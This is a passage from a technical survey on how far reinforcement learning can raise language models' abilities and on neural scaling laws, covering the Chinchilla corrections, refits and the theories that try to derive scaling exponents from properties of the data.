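Because errors compound over a long task, as in the Tower of Hanoi, greater reliability at each step can look like a new ability. If training raises a model's accuracy on each of 20 steps from 50% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about one in a million to 82%, even though the base model could already do each step half the time.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested whether models can learn to combine skills. They first taught a model a set of functions that each turn one string of letters into another. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to apply one function to the result of another, but training on simple combinations did. The model could then handle more complex combinations. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

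*Composition-RL* (2026) applied a similar approach to ordinary problems, chaining them so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on two-part chains instead of single problems raised accuracy on three-part chains from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages for single attempts, so they don't show whether the base models would have caught up given more attempts.

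Other experiments showed less transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills produced strong gains on each skill but unreliable gains on problems that combined them, much like Yuan and colleagues' training on single functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with their results. In that study, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations helped only if the model had previously been trained on chains of two. Chains of three may have been too hard to start with, so that the model almost never received a reward.

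An experiment in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) supports that explanation. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

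On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42%. When the training problems were far beyond the model's abilities, the gains disappeared.

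### What remains of the ceiling

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Yue and colleagues mostly used familiar mathematics, where there is little left to gain when a model gets many attempts. With 8,192 attempts, the base model in the ProRL comparison solved 99.6% of one 500-problem mathematics benchmark, leaving only two problems for a trained model to add. The studies with the clearest gains used unfamiliar or specialised tasks, and often chose training problems that were just within the model's reach. Some of them also stopped at 128 or 256 attempts, where a base model can look incapable even if it would catch up with more. The effect of longer training is less consistent. ProRL made some puzzles much easier for its model, but in another run that Wu and colleagues tracked, losses on olympiad problems grew as training went on.

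Most of this evidence fits the narrower claim that reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing rewards mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already sometimes do, and stalls on problems the model almost never solves during training. This is an empirical generalisation about particular methods, based so far on models with at most 32 billion parameters. It is compatible with progress over several rounds of training, because success at one level of difficulty can bring the next within reach.

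The strongest challenge comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a game about robot-sorting factories. The solutions had to be written in a new programming language, invented for the study so that no model could have seen it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Ordinary training with all-or-nothing rewards made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and after about 100 training steps returned to all-or-nothing rewards. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

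The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, so partial credit doesn't always work. Even where it succeeded, the base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems, because 128 attempts per problem is too few to rule that out. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt could plausibly fail 12,800 times in a row, yet it would solve 56% of such problems within 8,192 attempts each.

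A decisive experiment would give the base model at least as many attempts at the test problems as training used. At the researchers' default settings, each training step used 768 attempts, so 550 steps used about 420,000, or about 4,200 for each of the 100 test problems. The base model would also need a generous length limit and a checker that accepts any clear answer format. If it still failed every time while the trained model solved most of the problems in one attempt, the ceiling claim would be false for that task. If the base model solved them too, training would have made rare successes common, as it did with the dice.

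## The scaling law for training loss and its corrections

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, and developers use scaling laws to decide how large to make that model and how much text to train it on. Researchers have corrected the best-known of these laws several times since 2020. The corrections overturned the practical advice drawn from it and changed the estimate of the irreducible loss, but changed the predicted loss for a large model of the time by only a few per cent.

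### The advice to build larger models

As well as varying the number of parameters, Kaplan and colleagues varied the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and tried networks of different shapes. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly if the number of parameters stayed the same. Scale mattered much more. Their three power laws had these exponents:

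| Quantity | Exponent | A tenfold increase multiplies the loss by |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 0.80 |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 0.89 |

The last row concerns how to split compute between parameters and data. Compute grows with parameters multiplied by tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, so the amount of data grew as only C^0.27. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer following this advice would use about 155 times as many parameters but only about 6.5 times as much text.

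Later studies have reproduced the compute exponent. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys them and finds that nearly all of those that fitted a power law without a floor got an exponent of about 0.05.

Kaplan and colleagues also stated in advance that their laws would stop holding at some scale, because the laws eventually contradict each other. If the data grow with compute C only as C^0.27, the law for data lets the loss fall no faster than about C^(−0.03), while the law for compute has it falling as C^(−0.05). They calculated that the conflict would begin at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, although that point could be off by a factor of ten either way. The laws had to break down by then, and they conjectured that 1.7 might be roughly the entropy of natural language.

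### Chinchilla's three estimates

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla paper, used over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Its researchers estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
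2. They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes within each budget, and found the size at the bottom of each U-shaped curve.
3. They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

The exponents for parameters were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. All three are close to one half, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer would increase each about 32-fold.

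The formula in the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text. With the published constants, it becomes

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The best division of compute is the point where increasing N by 1% lowers the loss as much as increasing D by 1%. If one of them helped more, the developer could lower the loss further by shifting compute towards it. Solving for this point gives N growing as C^(β/(α+β)), so the recommended growth rate depends only on the ratio of α to β.

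The agreement between the floor of 1.69 and the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues had conjectured means little. Both are losses per token, and the two groups used different text and tokenized it differently.

To test their advice, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. This tested the advice at a larger scale, because Chinchilla was over four times as large as any model used in the fits.

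### Why the two studies disagreed

The Chinchilla paper attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually during a warm-up period and then lower it. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had barely begun to fall by the point at which the shorter runs were compared.

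In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the earlier method on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected it in stages. The table shows how the exponent for parameters changed on one of their two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent for parameters |
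|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the operations in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

(The first figure is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their original estimate of 0.88 for inefficient batch sizes.)

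The last layer turns the network's internal result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more text than some small models should have trained on in total. Every model also processed the same amount of text in each step, a batch size of about 524,000 tokens, which allowed the small models only a few hundred steps.

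Lowering the learning rate reduced the loss but had little effect on the best division of compute. The final set-up matched the Chinchilla result without lowering the learning rate, so the Chinchilla paper gave the right advice but misidentified the cause.

The mistakes that mattered all affected small models most. On logarithmic axes, an error at one end of a fitted line tilts the whole line, so the error in its predictions grows the further it is extended. In a reproduction of the original method, the best number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 across the compute budgets. After the corrections, it ranged from 14 to 16. A fitted law describes models trained in a particular way, and the law Kaplan and colleagues fitted partly reflected how poorly their settings suited small models.

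The revised advice has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the recommended division of compute between model size and training data still held.

### A refit that moved the floor

The constants in the formula held up less well. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the third method. They recovered the results of 245 runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, inferring each loss from the colour of a dot to within about 0.01. The published formula fitted these points badly.

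They found two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and D is so large that this change inflates the data term by about 13%. The fitting software had also stopped too early. The Chinchilla researchers confirmed that they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements smaller than the software's threshold for continuing.

The early stop also made the results look far too certain. The Chinchilla paper's third method gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. The unrounded constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, even though its developers had used 20.

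The refit, which left out five runs with unusually high losses, is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Its recommended ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with the first two methods. The table applies each version of the formula to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Constants | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
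|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla paper, as published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla paper, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Refit with the five unusual runs | 1.890 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 2.01 |

The published formula predicts a loss of 1.94 and the refit predicts 1.97, a difference of less than 2%. By the published constants, more parameters and data could still remove 0.25 of that loss, but by the refit they could remove only 0.16. The refit has a higher floor of permanent loss and a smaller data term, and these two changes nearly cancel in the total.

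They stop cancelling at larger scales. For a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the published formula predicts a loss of 1.81, which is below the refit's floor, while the refit predicts 1.89. The loss of such a model, trained and tested on the same kind of text, could therefore show which formula is wrong much more clearly than Chinchilla's own loss does.

Adding back the five unusual runs raises the floor from 1.82 to 1.89, more than twice the standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated for it. That standard error reflects how much the floor changes when the same runs are resampled, so it doesn't account for the choice of which runs to include. The exponent that determines how to divide compute hardly changes, from 0.513 to 0.512, so the same measurements can settle that division while leaving the floor uncertain.

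### What papers leave out

Other researchers found these errors because they could reconstruct enough of the original work to check it, which often isn't possible. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which gave a fitted law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or the trained models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or operations, the kind of choice that changed Porian and colleagues' exponent from 0.84 to 0.71.

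The evidence behind many laws is also thin. Most papers that reported their number of data points used fewer than 50, and one fit used four. Most trained no model with more than a billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far beyond the data a law remains accurate, and they proposed a checklist of details that every paper should report. Their own survey wrongly lists lowering the learning rate as one of Porian and colleagues' main causes. Porian and colleagues found that it mattered little.

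Even the number of starting guesses can affect the result. The usual software starts with many guesses at the constants, improves each one until small changes no longer help, and keeps the best. On a set of runs from the Llama 3 models, Mlodozeniec and Frei got a better fit from 32 starting guesses than from 3,125, because the smaller set happened to include a better starting point.

They propose a method that doesn't depend on luck. It divides the possible constants into regions, calculates how well any constants in each region could fit, and discards regions that cannot contain the best fit. This can prove that a fit is close to the best. The method can also calculate the full range of forecasts from all the nearly best fits, but for the Chinchilla formula, which has five constants, that took more computing power than they had.

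### Do more constants improve the forecast?

Better fitting cannot help if the formula has the wrong shape. According to the Chinchilla formula, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether a model trains on a billion tokens or a trillion. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this was wrong for their data, where increasing both together helped more than the two separate effects would suggest. They added one constant, k:

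L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Any other value makes the benefit of extra parameters depend on the amount of data, as in one of Kaplan and colleagues' formulas. Videau and colleagues compared their version with the Chinchilla formula and with Farseer, an earlier law with nine constants. The table shows the average error on runs they kept out of the fit.

| Formula | Constants | Within the fitted range | More data | Larger models and more data |
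|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.81% | 1.44% | 5.17% |
| Skaling | 6 | 0.33% | 0.58% | 0.70% |
| Farseer | 9 | 1.66% | 4.45% | 3.98% |

Adding one constant greatly reduced the error here, while adding four mostly increased it. The last column rests on only three runs, though, and on a second dataset the new constant reduced the corresponding error only from 2.46% to 2.31%. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was fairly close to 1 and the new formula did about as well as the old one. Farseer also did better in a different test, which held out the runs that used the most compute at each ratio of data to parameters. Its average error there was 0.80%, compared with 2.34% for Chinchilla and 0.60% for Skaling. Videau and colleagues acknowledge that Farseer may have done worse partly because it is harder to fit.

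The new constant can improve predictions for the next model while making the estimated floor even less certain. On the dataset in the table, the fitted floor fell from 1.75 to 1.14, and on the second dataset it fell from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. With k below 1, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks more slowly, which can produce the same flattening as a high floor in the Chinchilla formula. None of their runs was large enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

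Other formulas add many more constants. A broken scaling law joins several power laws with smooth bends, and each bend needs three constants for its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several quantities at once, including parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, in which more parameters or data always lower the loss, its formula can represent a loss that falls and then rises, as happens when a model starts to memorise its training data.

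Caballero and colleagues argue that including more relevant quantities cannot make a prediction worse. This is a theorem of information theory, but it applies to someone who knows the true probabilities. A researcher with 50 training runs has to estimate every constant from them, and Farseer's results show a real risk that extra constants will fit accidents in the data.

The better argument for the unified formula is that it also predicted held-out results considerably more accurately than simpler formulas in its developers' tests. But it can predict a bend only if the runs it was fitted to already show signs of one. Suppose the loss follows a straight line up to 10²² operations and bends sharply at 10²⁴. A formula with a bend fits the early runs equally well with the bend at 10²⁴, at 10²⁶ or nowhere. If researchers can add a bend after each failed forecast, no measurement can count against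 the formula. Fixing the number of bends before seeing the larger runs would prevent this.

### Experts, repeated text and rewards

Some extensions cover training methods that the original law did not. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so its total number of parameters no longer determines its compute. Li and colleagues describe a 2022 law by Aidan Clark and colleagues in which the benefit of extra experts depends on the size of the model and diminishes beyond a certain point. The Chinchilla paper objected that Clark and colleagues had trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have understated the benefit. Kaplan and colleagues' work had a similar weakness.

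For repeated text, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023 that each extra pass over the data is worth less than the one before. Caballero and colleagues give the formula, which replaces D with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U + U·r·(1 − e^(−R/r))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and r is a fitted constant. Suppose r is 15 and a developer has 100 billion tokens. Four passes are then worth about 372 billion fresh tokens, nearly as much as 400 billion. Forty passes are worth about 1.5 trillion instead of 4 trillion, and no number of passes is worth more than 1.6 trillion. A limited supply of text therefore sets a second floor on the loss, above E, and a developer can lower that floor only by finding more text. The formula leaves out the harm that too many passes can do, because the effective amount of data never goes down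 as passes are added.

Reinforcement learning needs a different measure because its aim is to earn rewards rather than predict text. Studies in Li and colleagues' survey used playing strength in games or the score a separate reward model gives an answer. A law fitted to such scores may be useful, but it needs its own evidence because the accuracy of the law for loss doesn't carry over to it.

### Forecasts made in advance

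A forecast made before a training run finishes is a stronger test of a scaling law than a fit to completed runs, because nobody can adjust the formula to suit the answer. In an early example, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the law to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reported that the prediction was highly accurate, but it did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

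The Marin project has since made a similar forecast publicly. Its Delphi models, released in 2026, follow one recipe that sets the size, data and learning rate for each compute budget. The team registered a forecast for the largest run in advance, according to the description of one of the models, marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, using about 10²³ operations. The forecast, based on runs that used 300 times less compute, was within 0.2% of the final loss.

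This is very accurate, even though small percentages of the loss can represent a lot of compute. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, lowering Chinchilla's predicted loss by 2% would take about five times the compute if parameters and data grew equally, while lowering it by 0.2% would take only about 15% more. A prediction within 0.2% is therefore useful for planning an expensive run, whereas an error of 2% would have been a poor result.

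Both forecasts concerned the total loss at one amount of compute, so they could succeed even if the floor was wrong. Mlodozeniec and Frei also found very different curves that fitted four sets of runs, including the Delphi runs, at least as well as the usual curve did. Those curves disagreed at 300 times the compute of the largest run in the set, and nobody has yet trained a Delphi model with that much compute to check them.

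## Attempts to derive the scaling law from assumptions about data

The Delphi forecast was accurate to within 0.2%, but a fitted formula doesn't explain why its exponents have the values they do. Several groups have tried to derive the exponents from properties of the data. They prove that data with a certain property produce a power law with a certain exponent, then add the bridge premise that real text or images have that property. Researchers can then measure the property, calculate the exponent it implies, and compare it with the observed exponent.

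### Data on a surface of dimension d

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space. But photographs of one face turning from left to right differ only in the angle of the face, so they lie along a curve in that space. A manifold is a smooth surface with any number of dimensions, and this curve is a manifold with intrinsic dimension d = 1.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that a larger network cuts the data manifold into smaller cells:

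1. Covering a manifold of dimension d with cells of side s takes about s^(−d) cells.
2. The number of cells grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d).
3. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces. Within a cell, a flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows as the square of the miss, or s⁴.
4. The loss above the floor therefore falls as N^(−4/d).

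Halving the side of the cells divides this loss by 16. Halving the side takes four times as many parameters if d is 2, but about a million times as many if d is 20. If the function is unusually simple, the loss can fall faster, so 4/d is a lower bound on the exponent.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' final layer, and it matched 4 divided by the observed exponent almost exactly. They also summed the outputs of three teachers with three inputs each. The total dimension was about nine, but the exponent was the one for three dimensions, as they had predicted for a network that can learn the parts separately.

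The theory fitted language less well. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the dimension measured in a small GPT-2 model was at least 90. The exponent satisfies the lower bound of 4/90, or about 0.044, but is well above it. Using tokens from a single passage gave a dimension of about 7, which suggests that text has no single dimension.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, proved a related theorem about data. If the network fits all D training points exactly, and neither it nor the true function changes too abruptly, the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d), because the distance from a new point to the nearest training point shrinks at that rate. Raising the exponent from 1/d to 4/d takes stronger assumptions about smoothness, and Bahri and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that the loss usually falls no faster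 than this.

In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024), Havrilla and Liao derived exponents of 2/(2+d) for data and 2/d for parameters. They trained models on web text, database code and the TinyStories children's stories. The predicted data exponents came within 0.02 of the observed ones, which were all between 0.10 and 0.15. An error of 0.02 changes the forecast by about 15% after a thousandfold increase in data. The prediction for parameters was worse. Their estimate of d for web text, about 16, implies an exponent of 0.13, compared with 0.076 for GPT-2.

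Their dimension is also far below Sharma and Kaplan's 90. Both groups used a network's final layer, but they sampled tokens differently and mostly used different estimators. Until researchers agree on how to measure d for text, a match with the observed exponent is weak evidence.

Inferring the data's dimension from the scaling exponent avoids having to measure it, but the exponent then can't be used to test the theory. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) divides 2 by the Chinchilla exponent to get a dimension of about 5.7 for language. The same calculation gives 26 with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, and the paper attributes the difference to undertrained models. Kaplan and colleagues' fit also had no term for irreducible loss, which lowers the fitted exponent.

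### A spectrum of stronger and weaker directions

People's heights and weights vary most along one direction (overall size) and less along another (heaviness for a given height). Any dataset has such directions, and its spectrum is the list of variances along them, from largest to smallest.

Suppose the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−(1+a)). A linear model, which only adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features, learns each direction at a speed proportional to its variance, so it learns the highest-variance directions first. After it has learned n directions, the unexplained variance is the sum of the remaining terms, which is roughly proportional to n^(−a).

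For linear models trained to completion, Bahri and colleagues derived that the loss falls as a power law with exponent a in both data and parameters. They measured the spectrum of features that random networks computed from images of handwritten digits, and the loss fell at about the rate the spectrum implied. They also used a theorem by Hermann Weyl, which links the spectrum to the manifold's dimension, d, to show that a is proportional to 1/d for smooth functions. The manifold and spectrum explanations therefore describe the same structure.

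Extremely wide networks can behave like linear models. But language models learn their own features during training, so nobody can measure the relevant spectrum beforehand.

### Knowledge in discrete pieces

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model learns separate facts and skills, such as continuing a numbered list. They also assume that each fact or skill is either learned or not, that models learn the most frequently used ones first, and that the k-th most used one has a frequency proportional to k^(−(a+1)).

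If a is 1, the second piece is used a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. If each missing piece costs the same whenever it is needed, a model that has learned the first n pieces has a remaining loss proportional to

1/(n+1)^(a+1) + 1/(n+2)^(a+1) + …

This sum is close to the area under the curve x^(−(a+1)) beyond n, which is n^(−a)/a. The table shows the share of the removable loss that remains. The value 0.083 is the exponent Michaud and colleagues measured for parameter count in the Pythia language models.

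| Pieces learned | Loss remaining if a = 1 | Loss remaining if a = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 30% |

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the parameter exponent is a. The data exponent is different because a model needs a minimum number of examples of each piece. With D examples, the rarest piece it can learn satisfies D·n^(−(a+1)) = constant, so n grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the data exponent is a/(a+1).

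Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 parity problems with power-law frequencies. Networks learned each problem fairly suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work on data designed to fit the theory.

For language, the theory predicts that the frequencies of skills fall with a slope of −1.083. To look for skills, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Since a could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44 within that range, the test could hardly have failed. The observed exponent is also uncertain, since it nearly doubled when Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same Pythia losses with a floor.

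Most tokens gradually became easier to predict as models grew. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such tokens depends on many pieces of knowledge or skill. But they call the assumption that these pieces are discrete probably their riskiest, and they accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

The relation between the two exponents, which Havrilla and Liao's formulas also imply, can be tested without finding any skills. From Chinchilla's published parameter exponent of 0.34, the relation predicts a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. But Besiroglu and colleagues' refit corrects the parameter exponent to 0.35 and the data exponent to 0.37. From 0.35, the relation predicts a data exponent of 0.26, well below the refit's 0.37. The corrected exponents fit the spectrum theory better, since it makes the two equal.

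Other work extends the idea of discrete pieces. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found that the frequencies of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derived both discrete pieces and a single manifold from one random model, which links neighbouring data points if the same function works for both. When there are few links, the data form separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, but as links are added, one giant cluster comes to dominate. At the threshold between these two regimes, the exponent a is 1 for high-dimensional data, far above any exponent observed for language. Brill does not establish how to convert the model's units of capacity into parameters, and tested the theory only on toy data.

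### An exponent from the statistics of language

The most direct test so far is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict the data exponent from two measurements of text:

- The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens a reader can use.
- The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β).

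In a dataset of P tokens, random noise in a measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). Correlations between tokens n apart shrink as n^(−β), and a model can detect them only if they exceed this noise, so the longest usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the loss above its floor falls as n^(−γ) with context length n, it then falls as P^(−γ/(2β)) with dataset size.

For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent, γ/(2β), is 0.185. Ten times as much text therefore makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and multiplies the loss above the floor by 0.65. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.

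The researchers trained models on datasets of increasing size and compared the slopes. The predicted ranges below are plus or minus one standard error, and the observed ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Text | Predicted exponent | Observed, five smallest datasets | Observed, all datasets used |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.172–0.198 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.149–0.175 |
| WikiText | 0.116–0.166 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 |

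This is a good result for a formula with no constants fitted to the loss curve. The theory also passed a more detailed test. It predicts how to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths so that they coincide, and they nearly did.

Some caution is still necessary. The researchers estimated γ from trained networks, although several kinds of network gave similar values. For WikiText, the central estimate rests on three points. Both γ and the observed exponents come from straight-line fits on logarithmic axes, without a floor term. The TinyStories slope also flattens as the datasets grow. The theory allows for this once the usable context approaches the model's maximum, but a floor would also cause this flattening.

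Havrilla and Liao also trained on TinyStories and observed an exponent below 0.15. Each theory roughly matched its own group's measurement, but the measurements differ. The two groups tokenized the text differently and used different ranges of data, so the observed exponent may partly reflect those choices.

### Do exponents belong to the data?

If the derivations are right, the data largely determine the exponents. Sharma and Kaplan predicted that architecture affects the exponent only through d, and noted that transformers and LSTMs, an older design, had shown similar exponents over a wide range of sizes. Bahri and colleagues found that switching image datasets or adding noise changed the exponent greatly, but merging the labels into broader categories did not.

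Barkeshli and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on different kinds of data. The parameter exponent was about 0.98 on text generated from a table of token pairs and 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer transformer. It was 0.50 both on text generated by a two-layer transformer and on real web text.

They also showed that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none. They trained transformers to predict the next stop on a random walk through a network of 8,192 points. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The derivations give sufficient rather than necessary conditions, so this result doesn't refute them. But it does mean that a power law in the loss is not, by itself, evidence for a power law in skills or correlations.

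The training method may also matter. Barkeshli and colleagues got a parameter exponent of 0.35 on web text with standard settings and 0.50 with maximal update parameterisation, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a network's width. The context length and batch size also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that learning time is inversely proportional to a skill's frequency only under plain gradient descent, while language models are trained with more elaborate optimisers. In principle, the best possible optimiser for each network size might remove the power law in parameters, because small networks often fail to learn functions they could represent.

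Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep architectures shares the same exponents and differs only in constant factors. Their derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context it can detect. They confirmed this for one of their transformers but expect it to fail for shallow networks. Another class of architectures could do better, since convolutional networks had already learned one kind of artificial hierarchical data from fewer examples than the theory would require.

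Whether a new architecture changes the exponent or only lowers the loss by a fixed proportion affects how developers should test it. If it lowers the loss above the floor by 10% at every size and the exponent stays at 0.35, the gain is equivalent to about 35% more parameters at any scale, and small experiments can measure it. If it instead raises the exponent from 0.35 to 0.50, and both designs perform equally at 10 million parameters, the old design would need to be about 19 times larger to match the new one at 10 billion. A test at 10 million parameters would show no benefit, and forecasts based on the old exponent would be too pessimistic. Developers therefore need to test new designs at several sizes, taking the same care over the loss floor that Lourie and colleagues' comparison required.

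### What a derivation adds to a fit

A successful derivation can predict the exponent for a new kind of text before anyone trains a series of models on it. It can also indicate where the power law should change. In WikiText, correlations weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the short-range rate. Their formula therefore implies a different exponent once the usable context extends well past that distance, which could not be predicted from a power law fitted to smaller runs.

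The premises are still empirical, and the evidence for them covers a narrow range. Even with the largest datasets Cagnetta and colleagues studied, models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Havrilla and Liao's theorem assumes that training finds the best possible network of a given kind, which nobody has proved for real training.

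For planning a training run, a fitted scaling law is also far more precise than the theory's prediction. Under the range of exponents predicted for WikiText, a thousandfold increase in data would reduce the loss above the floor to between 32% and 45% of its starting value. The theory doesn't predict the floor or the starting loss, so developers would still have to train models to find them.

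## From lower loss to new abilities

The loss is an average over every token in a text, so a model can gain a rare skill with almost no change in its loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 5% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by 3, but the average loss falls by only 0.00003. If the average is about 2, even a forecast as accurate as Delphi's could be off by 0.004, more than 100 times as much. Inferring abilities from a loss law therefore requires a further premise that connects loss to abilities.

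### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that often share a name. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law of training compute, and the strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Researchers connect the two through what the paper calls the compression hypothesis. It holds that a model can predict unfamiliar text well only by finding compact regularities in its training data, and that these regularities amount to a simulation of whatever produced the text. Some evidence for this comes from language models trained on the board game Othello, which build an internal representation of the board and use it to choose moves.

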